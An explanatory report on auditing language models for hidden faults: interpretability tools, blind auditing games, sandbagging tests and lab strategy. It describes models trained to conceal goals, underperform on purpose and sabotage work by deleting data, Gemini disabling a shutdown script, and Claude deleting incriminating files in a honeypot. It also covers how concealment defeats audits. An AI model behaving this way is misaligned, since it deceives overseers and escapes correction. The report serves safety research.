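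In small artificial models whose contents he knew exactly, Dingeto found that the two copies could develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might write "Tuesday" whenever an activation stands for Friday, and the reconstructor could learn to translate it back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of private codes in Claude's autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. But a faithful translation would keep the false "Tuesday", so this check can't rule out such a code.

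Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. They applied it only in the last 50 training steps, because descriptions became vague when they used it throughout. They also found that the descriptions' scores for identifying a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving.

Šekrst and Geld see a basic problem with the method, which is that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. The verbalizer is a large neural network that nobody fully understands, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it might draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. The method also doesn't yet provide a dependable measurement. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 test by Adam Karvonen and others in which several tools that read activations, including these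 autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

The successes in the Opus 4.6 audit support using descriptions more narrowly, to suggest causes that researchers then check independently. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might instead treat a description as testimony, or the absence of incriminating descriptions as proof of innocence. The second mistake would be especially serious because examiners usually read only a small sample. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text, much of it probably false in its details.

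## Blind tests on models with deliberately planted faults

Nobody can count how many faults a method misses in an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of its faults. Researchers therefore train a known fault into a model, which they call a model organism, after the mice and flies in which biologists study disease. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what the fault is try to find it, and the people who planted it check the answer. The planted fault provides the ground truth, as a tissue sample does for a prostate scan.

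### A goal hidden in Claude

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large auditing game. It used a version of Claude trained to get high ratings from reward models, even where this made its answers worse for users. The fault is fairly realistic, since ordinary models also learn to exploit flaws in these ratings, which is one reason they flatter people. Anthropic later tested natural language autoencoders on the same model.

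The training had three stages. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, then trained it to act on most of these biases, and finally trained it not to reveal them when questioned. They left five biases out of the second stage to see whether the model would exploit those too. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training in simplified form on an open Llama model. The Llama version did exploit the omitted biases, which suggests that it had learned a general goal as well as a list of habits.

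Four teams investigated the Claude model without knowing its goal. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks described human teams spending a few days on such audits.

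The winning teams had the training data as well as the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes their success largely to the training samples. The invented documents described the biases openly, so a team could learn a lot by searching the text. No team had the weights without the data, so the game did not separate the effects of the two.

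Sparse autoencoders did contribute, as the teams that used them found features that became active when the model was pursuing its hidden goal, even on harmless requests. However, the interpretability team's autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents, which gave the team an advantage. The replication instead used an autoencoder made for the original Llama model. Among the 20 strongest features, the researchers found one that was active when the model exploited quite different biases, including those towards needless decimal places and film recommendations. In the original model, the same feature responded mainly to technical text, such as chemistry and machine learning. The researchers already knew the model's hidden goal when they found the feature, and they ran no auditing game, so they can't tell whether an investigator would have recognised its importance.

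Black-box methods could also get information out of Claude. Marks and colleagues had trained the model not to reveal its goal when answering as an assistant, but it did so in 1.2% of samples when they made it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when a prompt described the assistant in the third person. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the replication, so whether these methods work depends on how the model has learned to conceal its goal.

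People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may be too high. Later, the agents with natural language autoencoders sometimes found the goal without the training data, which provided the missing comparison.

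### AuditBench

Testing with a single planted goal can't show which tools work on other kinds of fault. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 faults. The faults include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the tests.

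The researchers planted each fault in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing. The milder method trained a model on corrected transcripts in which it no longer confessed. The stricter one also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Before this training, models taught with documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models taught with conversations on about 9%. After the stricter training, the rates were about 2% and 1%, according to the researchers' own summary of AuditBench.

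The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it named up to ten possible faults, and it succeeded if any was right. The agent ran 16 times on every model with each tool, so each percentage below is based on 896 audits.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
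| Text completion, with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion makes the model continue text outside the chat format, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply. The three best tools used another language model to generate varied prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these three techniques scored no better than chat.

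Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. The results depended heavily on how the models had been trained.

| How the fault was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points better than chat |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point of difference |
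| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points worse |

The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. Much of the loss comes from steering towards honesty, which made models admit to faults they didn't have. The other four tools average about three points better than chat, far less than the 16 to 23 points gained with the best black-box tools.

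Some clear successes don't show up in the averages. In one model with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It succeeded in 8 runs with the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance, and in 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped there. When the investigator made the model write user messages, the model wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as an Anthropic employee and found the bias in at least 14 of 16 runs.

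### Why good evidence may not help

AuditBench also tested the tools without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output pointed to the fault. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the investigator's results.

One reason is that the investigator often didn't use the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Irrelevant output was another problem. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that only chatted, and they spent many of their questions following up on the summaries' suggestions, such as self-preservation. They found some faults that the chat-only agents usually missed, but overlooked others that those agents usually caught.

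An investigator can be shown relevant evidence and still fail to use it. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to test whether the model was cheating. A more capable investigator might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, a tool that reveals useful information works as a scan only if someone knows what to do with that information.

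### Drawing out a secret

Sometimes the planted fault is a single piece of knowledge, which makes it easier to study what a tool extracts. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models that play Taboo, like the one in the demonstration of activation oracles. When the secret word was "smile", the logit lens gave it a high probability around layers 30 to 37, though the model never wrote it.

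*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea more widely, using three types of model. The first kept a secret word. The second followed coded instructions in its prompt and refused to reveal them. The third gave advice suited to the user's gender but denied knowing it. A small language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from a conversation and the output of one tool.

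On ordinary requests, the logit lens and autoencoders clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. When the researchers applied the same tools to the models from before they were trained on the secret, the output gave the auditor almost no help. This is good evidence that the tools had been detecting the secret itself.

However, when the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling did better than white-box tools. In prefilling, the auditor starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is" and lets the model continue. This and a similar trick succeeded over 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender, but hardly anything worked on the secret word. This is probably because a model can refuse to answer without first retrieving the secret, so its activations may contain no sign of it. That seriously limits any scan of activations, because the examiner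 needs a prompt that makes the model use the knowledge in question.

A comparison like this can also make a white-box tool look better than it is, if asking the model would have revealed the same information. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) controls for this by giving both kinds of method the same record of questions and answers and varying whether the model's explanations are truthful, false or missing. When the explanations were truthful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were false or missing, some white-box methods helped, including one that estimates how strongly each part of the computation affects the answer, but most of the other methods failed. Access to a model's internals is therefore most valuable when the model doesn't explain itself truthfully, but only with a method that identifies what the model bases its decision on.

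### Models that hide their abilities

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report a fault in a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included both honest models and sandbagging ones, which deliberately do worse on tests than they could. The investigators lost badly. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

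A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models performed poorly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three had no such fault. The password had to raise the score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more, to prove that the ability was still there. The red team could also give models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms.

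A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and using probes. To win, the team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each honest model. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it accused all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, one fewer than it would have got by declaring every model honest.

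Unlike in AuditBench, a white-box method did better than the black-box ones here. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers, and neither transcripts nor prompting exposed them. Probes indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team struggled to decide how far to trust them. The results probably differ from AuditBench's because a model with a political bias eventually shows it in what it writes, while a sandbagger that imitates a weaker model well doesn't reveal itself in its answers.

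The most effective method was to train each model briefly on the test's own questions. A single correct example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

After the game, the researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder. Features related to errors, hedging and refusal were stronger in the sandbagging models. According to their forum post, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, this quick search may have left too much room for personal interpretation. The researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, which makes suggestive features much easier to find.

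### Are planted faults too easy to find?

Developers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, and this can leave an unnaturally clear trace. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training, on text unrelated to the fault. An AI agent given these differences identified the purpose of the training much better than agents limited to black-box methods. The result held for 33 model organisms with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* likewise finds that the changes behind planted behaviour are concentrated in a few directions in the weights. Ordinary training has many aims at once, so a fault that arises in it would probably leave a weaker and more scattered trace.

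This problem has already distorted at least one result. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained some of their models on little besides the secret, which made white-box methods look unrealistically effective on the secret word. They later mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also recommends diluting the training data this way.

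Artificial training can favor black-box tools too. In AuditBench, text completion with generated prompts found 86.6% of the faults planted with documents when the training against confession was mild, probably because continuing a text closely resembles training on documents. On models taught with conversations and strictly trained not to confess, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these groups most resembles a future model that develops a fault on its own, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on all of them.

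Another problem is that investigators often know there is something to find. The AuditBench agent had instructions to look for a planted behaviour, and Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what type of secret to guess. Someone who examines a new model before its release does not know whether there is anything to find, and may dismiss a faint clue as noise or stop searching too soon.

Anthropic addressed both problems in another blind test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used records of real work inside the company to train three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data. They added two models without this training. An automatic tester produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A researcher who normally helps assess new models had two hours to judge all five, and he classified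 them all correctly.

This result is encouraging because the test used the company's actual auditing procedure and included models without planted faults. But the researcher succeeded by reading transcripts and didn't need the models' internals. The sabotaging models also hadn't been trained to hide from an audit, and one wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning. The automatic tester's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The tester had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it went unnoticed among thousands of transcripts until the researcher read the most suspicious ones himself.

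Planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones in some respects. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbaggers didn't need to reason about their strategy, whereas a model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its chain of thought, though it might also resist attempts to restore its performance, which their models did not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted faults can vary greatly with the training method, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. These tests are probably most safely used to reject tools, because a tool that can't find a crude planted fault is unlikely to find a subtle natural one, while passing the test proves much less.

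### What a failed search is worth

Auditing games provide more evidence for discovery than for the other three claims an examination might support. Investigators have found faults that nobody had described to them, sometimes using the model's internals. The sandbagging game tested presence, because the blue team knew which property to look for. None of the games required investigators to explain how a model produced a particular output, so the games provide little evidence about explanation.

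Developers would most like to claim that a model has no hidden faults. Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors search a model for hidden goals and find none, "that will provide some assurance". Detection rates can be used to estimate how much. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that an audit finds 58% of these faults, the same rate as AuditBench's best tool, and never flags a sound model. It would catch 116 faulty models and pass the other 84 along with the 800 sound ones. A model that passed would still have a 9.5% chance of having a fault, compared with 20% before the audit.

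In the hardest AuditBench group, the success rate averaged only 22% across tools. At that rate, about 156 faulty models would pass, and an audit pass would lower the chance that a model has a fault only from 20% to 16%. These figures are optimistic because real auditors also flag sound models as faulty, as the sandbagging game showed. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, including a practice round, which is too small a sample to estimate how often this happens. The calculation also depends on the share of real models that have hidden faults, which researchers can't learn by planting more faults.

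## Comparisons with simpler methods, and the laboratories' change of course

A white-box method that finds a fault is worth the effort only if a simpler method would have missed it. The most successful tools on AuditBench were black-box. When researchers have compared white-box methods with one another, the simplest have usually performed best. Partly because of those results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Anthropic's team changed course a year later, for largely different reasons.

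### Probes and steering directions

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

score = w · x + b

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples as closely as possible.

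A steering direction takes even less work. The researcher averages the activations from texts that contain a concept, and subtracts the average from texts that don't:

v = average with the concept − average without it

Adding a multiple of this direction to an activation strengthens the concept, and subtracting one weakens it:

new activation = x + αv

A researcher can also remove the concept's direction entirely. If u is v rescaled to length 1, the formula is:

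new activation = x − (x · u)u

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) uses refusal as an example. If a model refuses harmful requests through a single direction, removing that direction should make it comply, and the team found in earlier experiments that it does.

The difference of means, v, can also serve as a detector that scores an activation x as v · x. A small example with two-entry activations shows how this detector differs from a trained probe.

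| Text | Activation | Difference-of-means score | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, first | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Fraud, second | (5, 3) | 10 | 2 |
| Ordinary, first | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary, second | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 |

The averages are (4, 2) for fraud and (2, 2) for ordinary texts, so their difference, v, is (2, 0). Scoring texts with v ignores the second entry and gives the same score to a fraudulent text and an ordinary one. A probe can learn to subtract the second entry from the first, which separates the two groups perfectly.

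For steering, v is the better choice. Adding it to the two ordinary activations gives (3, 1) and (5, 3), which are the activations of the fraudulent texts. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), gives (2, 0) and (4, 2). The probe would classify both as fraud, but neither matches an activation in the table, and the rest of the network might respond to them unpredictably.

### Detecting a concept someone has already named

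Sparse autoencoders seemed likely to improve on ordinary probes, which are trained on raw activations and can pick up accidental patterns in their training examples. A probe that uses only a few features from an autoencoder's dictionary, each with a readable meaning, should be less likely to fail on text that differs from those examples.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this idea. They trained autoencoder probes and linear probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training. Unfamiliar prompts are the right test for a safety tool because people who want to misuse a model keep inventing new ways to ask. The linear probes performed very well and needed little compute, and the autoencoder probes did worse. The team decided to deprioritize fundamental research on autoencoders.

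Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the advantage more widely, on 113 classification datasets. They chose four conditions in which ordinary probes should do poorly: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but this is weak evidence of an advantage, because two equally good methods would each win about half of a large set of comparisons by chance.

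Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether adding autoencoders to a toolkit of other methods would improve it. A user has to pick a method for each dataset before seeing the test results, so an extra method helps only if the user can tell when it will do better. The researchers could not design a toolkit with autoencoders that consistently beat toolkits without them.

Simpler methods turned out to find mistakes in the data about as well as autoencoders, which had looked promising for this too. Suppose that in a set of texts labelled "written by a person" or "written by AI", nearly all the human texts end with a full stop. An autoencoder probe might rely on a feature labelled "end of sentence", which would alert a researcher to the problem. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results "initially tricked" the researchers several times,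 and the advantage disappeared once they had worked hard on a competing method. They add that they had wanted autoencoders to win, which makes it less likely that they gave up on them too easily.

One likely reason for these results is that an autoencoder computes its features from the activation, so it can't add information, and it loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. It can help only by putting the information in a more convenient form. That matters less when labelled examples are available, because the probe can learn from the labels which parts of the activation are relevant.

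The result doesn't always hold. Google DeepMind mentions work in which autoencoders made better detectors of personal information, such as names and addresses, although they did worse when the data was only in English. On the available evidence, a developer who wants an alarm for one specific fault should usually try a linear probe first.

### Steering compared with just asking

The most direct comparison for steering is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford published in 2025, with Chris Potts among the authors. They took 500 concepts from the labels of autoencoder features and tried to make two small Gemma models from Google work each concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and reading fluently (f). The benchmark combines them as a harmonic mean:

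score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. An answer that scores 0 on any of the three gets 0 overall, as when a model talks enthusiastically about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question.

Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9. Steering with a difference of means averaged about 0.24, and steering with autoencoder features about 0.17. Steering with directions from trained probes scored lowest, at about 0.1, even though the same probes were excellent detectors. The two-entry example shows how a probe can detect a concept well but steer poorly.

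AxBench also tested detection, measured by how often a text containing a concept scores higher than one without it (chance is 0.5). Probes and differences of means both scored about 0.94, while autoencoder features chosen by their labels scored about 0.7. Using labelled examples to choose the features instead raised the autoencoders' score to about 0.92, so much of their failure at detection came from misleading feature labels.

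Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found that labels were also a large part of the problem in steering. Few features both respond to a concept in a text and push the output towards it. When they left out features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that need labelled examples. AxBench is therefore still good evidence against choosing features by their labels, but weaker evidence against autoencoders in general.

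Prompting has limits that AxBench doesn't test. A developer can ask a model to mention bridges, but a prompt saying it isn't being tested might itself look suspicious. In its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic therefore used steering to weaken the model's evaluation awareness. Google DeepMind describes the steering direction as coming from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did no better than this direction.

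### The Gemini model that avoided being shut down

Sometimes researchers don't need to examine a model's internals. Google DeepMind's team investigated an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of maths problems on a computer and learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like the drive for self-preservation that AI safety researchers have long worried about.

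Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the investigation in a July 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan began by reading the model's chain of thought. In some runs, the model reasoned that it had been told to solve ten problems and couldn't do so if the machine shut down. In others, it concluded that the easy maths and the script were so odd that the real task must be to disable the script. The team hypothesised that the model was confused about which instruction took priority.

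A chain of thought can be misleading, so this was only a hypothesis. Nanda mentions a study in which researchers asked models which of two elements has the larger atomic number, putting the question both ways round. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers and invented reasons for each. The team tested its hypothesis by changing the prompt. When the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, or that another model would take over, resistance fell to zero.

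These changes leave open the possibility that a clear order simply overruled a wish to survive. To test this, the researchers told the model in a further variant that after it finished the task they would wipe the machine, delete the model and replace it with a better one, and they asked it to let this happen. The model complied, although it had resisted when its task was interrupted. That pattern fits confusion about the task much better than self-preservation.

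The simple methods worked, so the team did not use the more elaborate ones it had planned as a fallback. But the finding applies only to Gemini in this setting. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies this kind of behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clarified instructions. DeepMind's researchers couldn't examine those models because OpenAI doesn't release their weights.

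### Why Google DeepMind's team gave up on full reverse-engineering

On 1 December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda had already told Wiblin that he no longer saw a realistic path to understanding models deeply and reliably in time. He used to think the field had a low chance of an enormous benefit, and had come to think it had a high chance of a medium one. He thinks no area of safety research can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but that finding deception with medium reliability would still be extremely helpful.

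The team's first reason was disappointment with the progress of the ambitious work, its own included. Google DeepMind lists several obstacles:

- Superposition can spread a feature across several layers as well as across the neurons of one layer.
- Modern models work through long chains of thought and use tools, so a single behaviour can involve thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random.
- Autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away.
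- Networks repair themselves. If a component adds 3 to an answer's score and a later one adds 2 when a researcher removes the first, the experiment shows a loss of only 1.
- Models built to be interpretable are still far too expensive at the size of leading systems.

The team thinks networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The field's successes have come from the clear part. Understanding only that part is adequate for explaining why a model usually does something, but not for ruling out a rare fault.

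A second reason was how the team had measured its progress. It spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders, mostly by reducing their error for a given number of active features. The researchers don't know how useful those improvements were, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for any practical purpose. They learned more in a short time from tasks such as detecting harmful prompts.

The team now starts each project from a practical goal and measures progress with a task on a current model. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. They may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything they can test. The team warns that success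 on a task can also be misleading. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on its task but miss any model that lies without such thoughts.

The third reason was that models had become more capable. Researchers can now study evaluation awareness and apparent scheming in real systems, whereas a few years earlier they could only speculate about them. The team wants some reverse-engineering to continue, calling it one bet among several, but thinks it should have to show its value on practical tasks, like all other work.

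### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's team had also aimed for a full account of how networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team's priorities "have shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

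DeepMind's team had stressed that the ambitious methods achieved little and that simple ones could do a lot. Lindsey stresses that white-box methods are increasingly needed, because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may stop being enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

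In the Gemini case, the simpler method worked because the model wrote down what it was trying to do. If a later model disabled a shutdown script without giving a reason, researchers could still vary the prompt, but they would have to guess which variations to try. Nanda called the readable chain of thought "very fragile" in 2025, so a comparison that black-box methods won that year may turn out differently with 2026 models.

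Anthropic also has to explain incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. Each concerns a single event, so a team can answer it without understanding the rest of the network.

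Both teams now judge interpretability by what it contributes to safety in the near future, but they work somewhat differently. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds practical tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, when he prefers to explore an interesting behaviour freely. Anthropic's team also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

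### Was the original programme a mistake?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, left interpretability out of his 2021 research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argued that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to compress it into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty. After DeepMind's announcement, Hendrycks thanked Nanda for changing course openly, since most people do it quietly, but wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

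The comparisons support part of this argument. Probes and steering directions are top-down tools of the kind Hendrycks recommends, and they have often outperformed dictionaries of millions of features. But they too work by reading or changing activations, so their success favours one way of using a model's internals over another. The argument about compression is also weaker for partial explanations such as the Dallas circuit, which covers a tiny part of Claude 3.5 Haiku but correctly predicted the results of experiments.

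Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, objects to the new direction for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks people usually can't foresee the practical value of a major scientific discovery. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and a rule that research must prove useful within ten years might have stopped them. He worries that a generation of safety researchers has settled for marginal improvements and may forget that a fundamental understanding of intelligence was ever a goal. Others replied that most progress comes from marginal improvements, which could reduce the risk substantially.

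A related worry is that practical tasks reward methods that work for reasons nobody understands. Nanda gave a good example in his interview, though not as an objection. In a well-known study, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the fact. Later work suggested that it had only drowned out the original. If a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". The edit had passed a sensible test, but not for the reason it seemed to. The difference between suppressing knowledge and deleting it matters for a model that is supposed to have forgotten how to make a biological weapon, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover.

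The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team argues that researchers already favor such work because they enjoy it, so one more researcher would probably do more good on practical problems. But it admits that it finds it hard to judge how the field's effort is distributed. Soon afterwards, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal in a personal post, citing his group's weight-sparse models as evidence of progress.

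Cammarata gives a different reason to continue. He distinguishes studying the network itself from training a second model, such as an autoencoder, to approximate what the network might look like untangled. In his account, the field began by studying networks directly and turned to second models only because neurons seemed hopelessly mixed. If he is right that most neurons are readable, the poor results of autoencoders are little evidence about whether reverse-engineering can work. But his neuron descriptions haven't yet been put through the kind of comparison with simpler methods that autoencoders lost, so his approach is about as untested in 2026 as autoencoders were in 2024.

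Some people who stopped working on autoencoders still defend them. A probe needs labelled examples, which researchers can't collect for a fault they haven't imagined. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are "actually pretty great" at suggesting hypotheses about an unfamiliar system, though they perform worse than probes and steering when the researcher already knows the concept. His team credits autoencoders with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and the closely related transcoders with revealing that models plan rhymes.

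Simple alternatives have worked here too. In the first auditing game, searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for the autoencoder. In another experiment, researchers used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. These results mean that the original experiments were easier than they looked, and so were weaker evidence for the autoencoder.

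The clearest advantage for a white-box method in discovery so far comes from the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, some months after DeepMind's announcement. When auditors had no access to the training data, those who used the autoencoders found the planted motive several times as often as those who used other tools. This is the kind of practical task that DeepMind's team asks for.

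## Case reports from release testing and incident investigations

Developers have also examined the internals of real models, either before releasing them or after something went wrong. Like a medical case report, each examination describes a single case in detail, and there is no ground truth against which to check its findings.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. In these, the model has a job at a company and could, for example, delete evidence against itself. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, published at its release, describes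 an attempt to find out how much this suspicion explained the model's good behaviour.

Ignoring every answer that mentions a test solves the problem only if any suspicion of a test always appears in the model's answers, so the researchers examined the model's internals.

The researchers first compared the final model with a version from partway through its training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one version, checked that it worked about equally well on others, and measured which features had become more active. On the honeypots, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased most. Features for fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose sharply on some of the tests. For the honeypots, the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't have caused the increase. On ordinary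 documents, feature activity hardly changed.

They also exaggerated the difference between two models' outputs. For every possible next token, they calculated:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If Sonnet 4 gives the word "test" a score of 1 and Sonnet 4.5 gives it 3, the amplified score at α = 1 is 5. The amplified model described the honeypots as tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and usually sooner. In one case, it did so where Sonnet 4.5 had not. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may be leaning towards the idea of a test even when it doesn't write that.

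In the third step, the researchers tried to weaken the suspicion by steering. They used ten autoencoder features and four directions derived from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They pushed the model away from the "fictional" or "test" side at every token while it worked through the honeypots.

Suppressing each of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8% to 9% of scenarios, but most directions gave rates between 1% and 5% or had no effect. In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan was about to expose its misconduct. It normally refused to delete the files, but with one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

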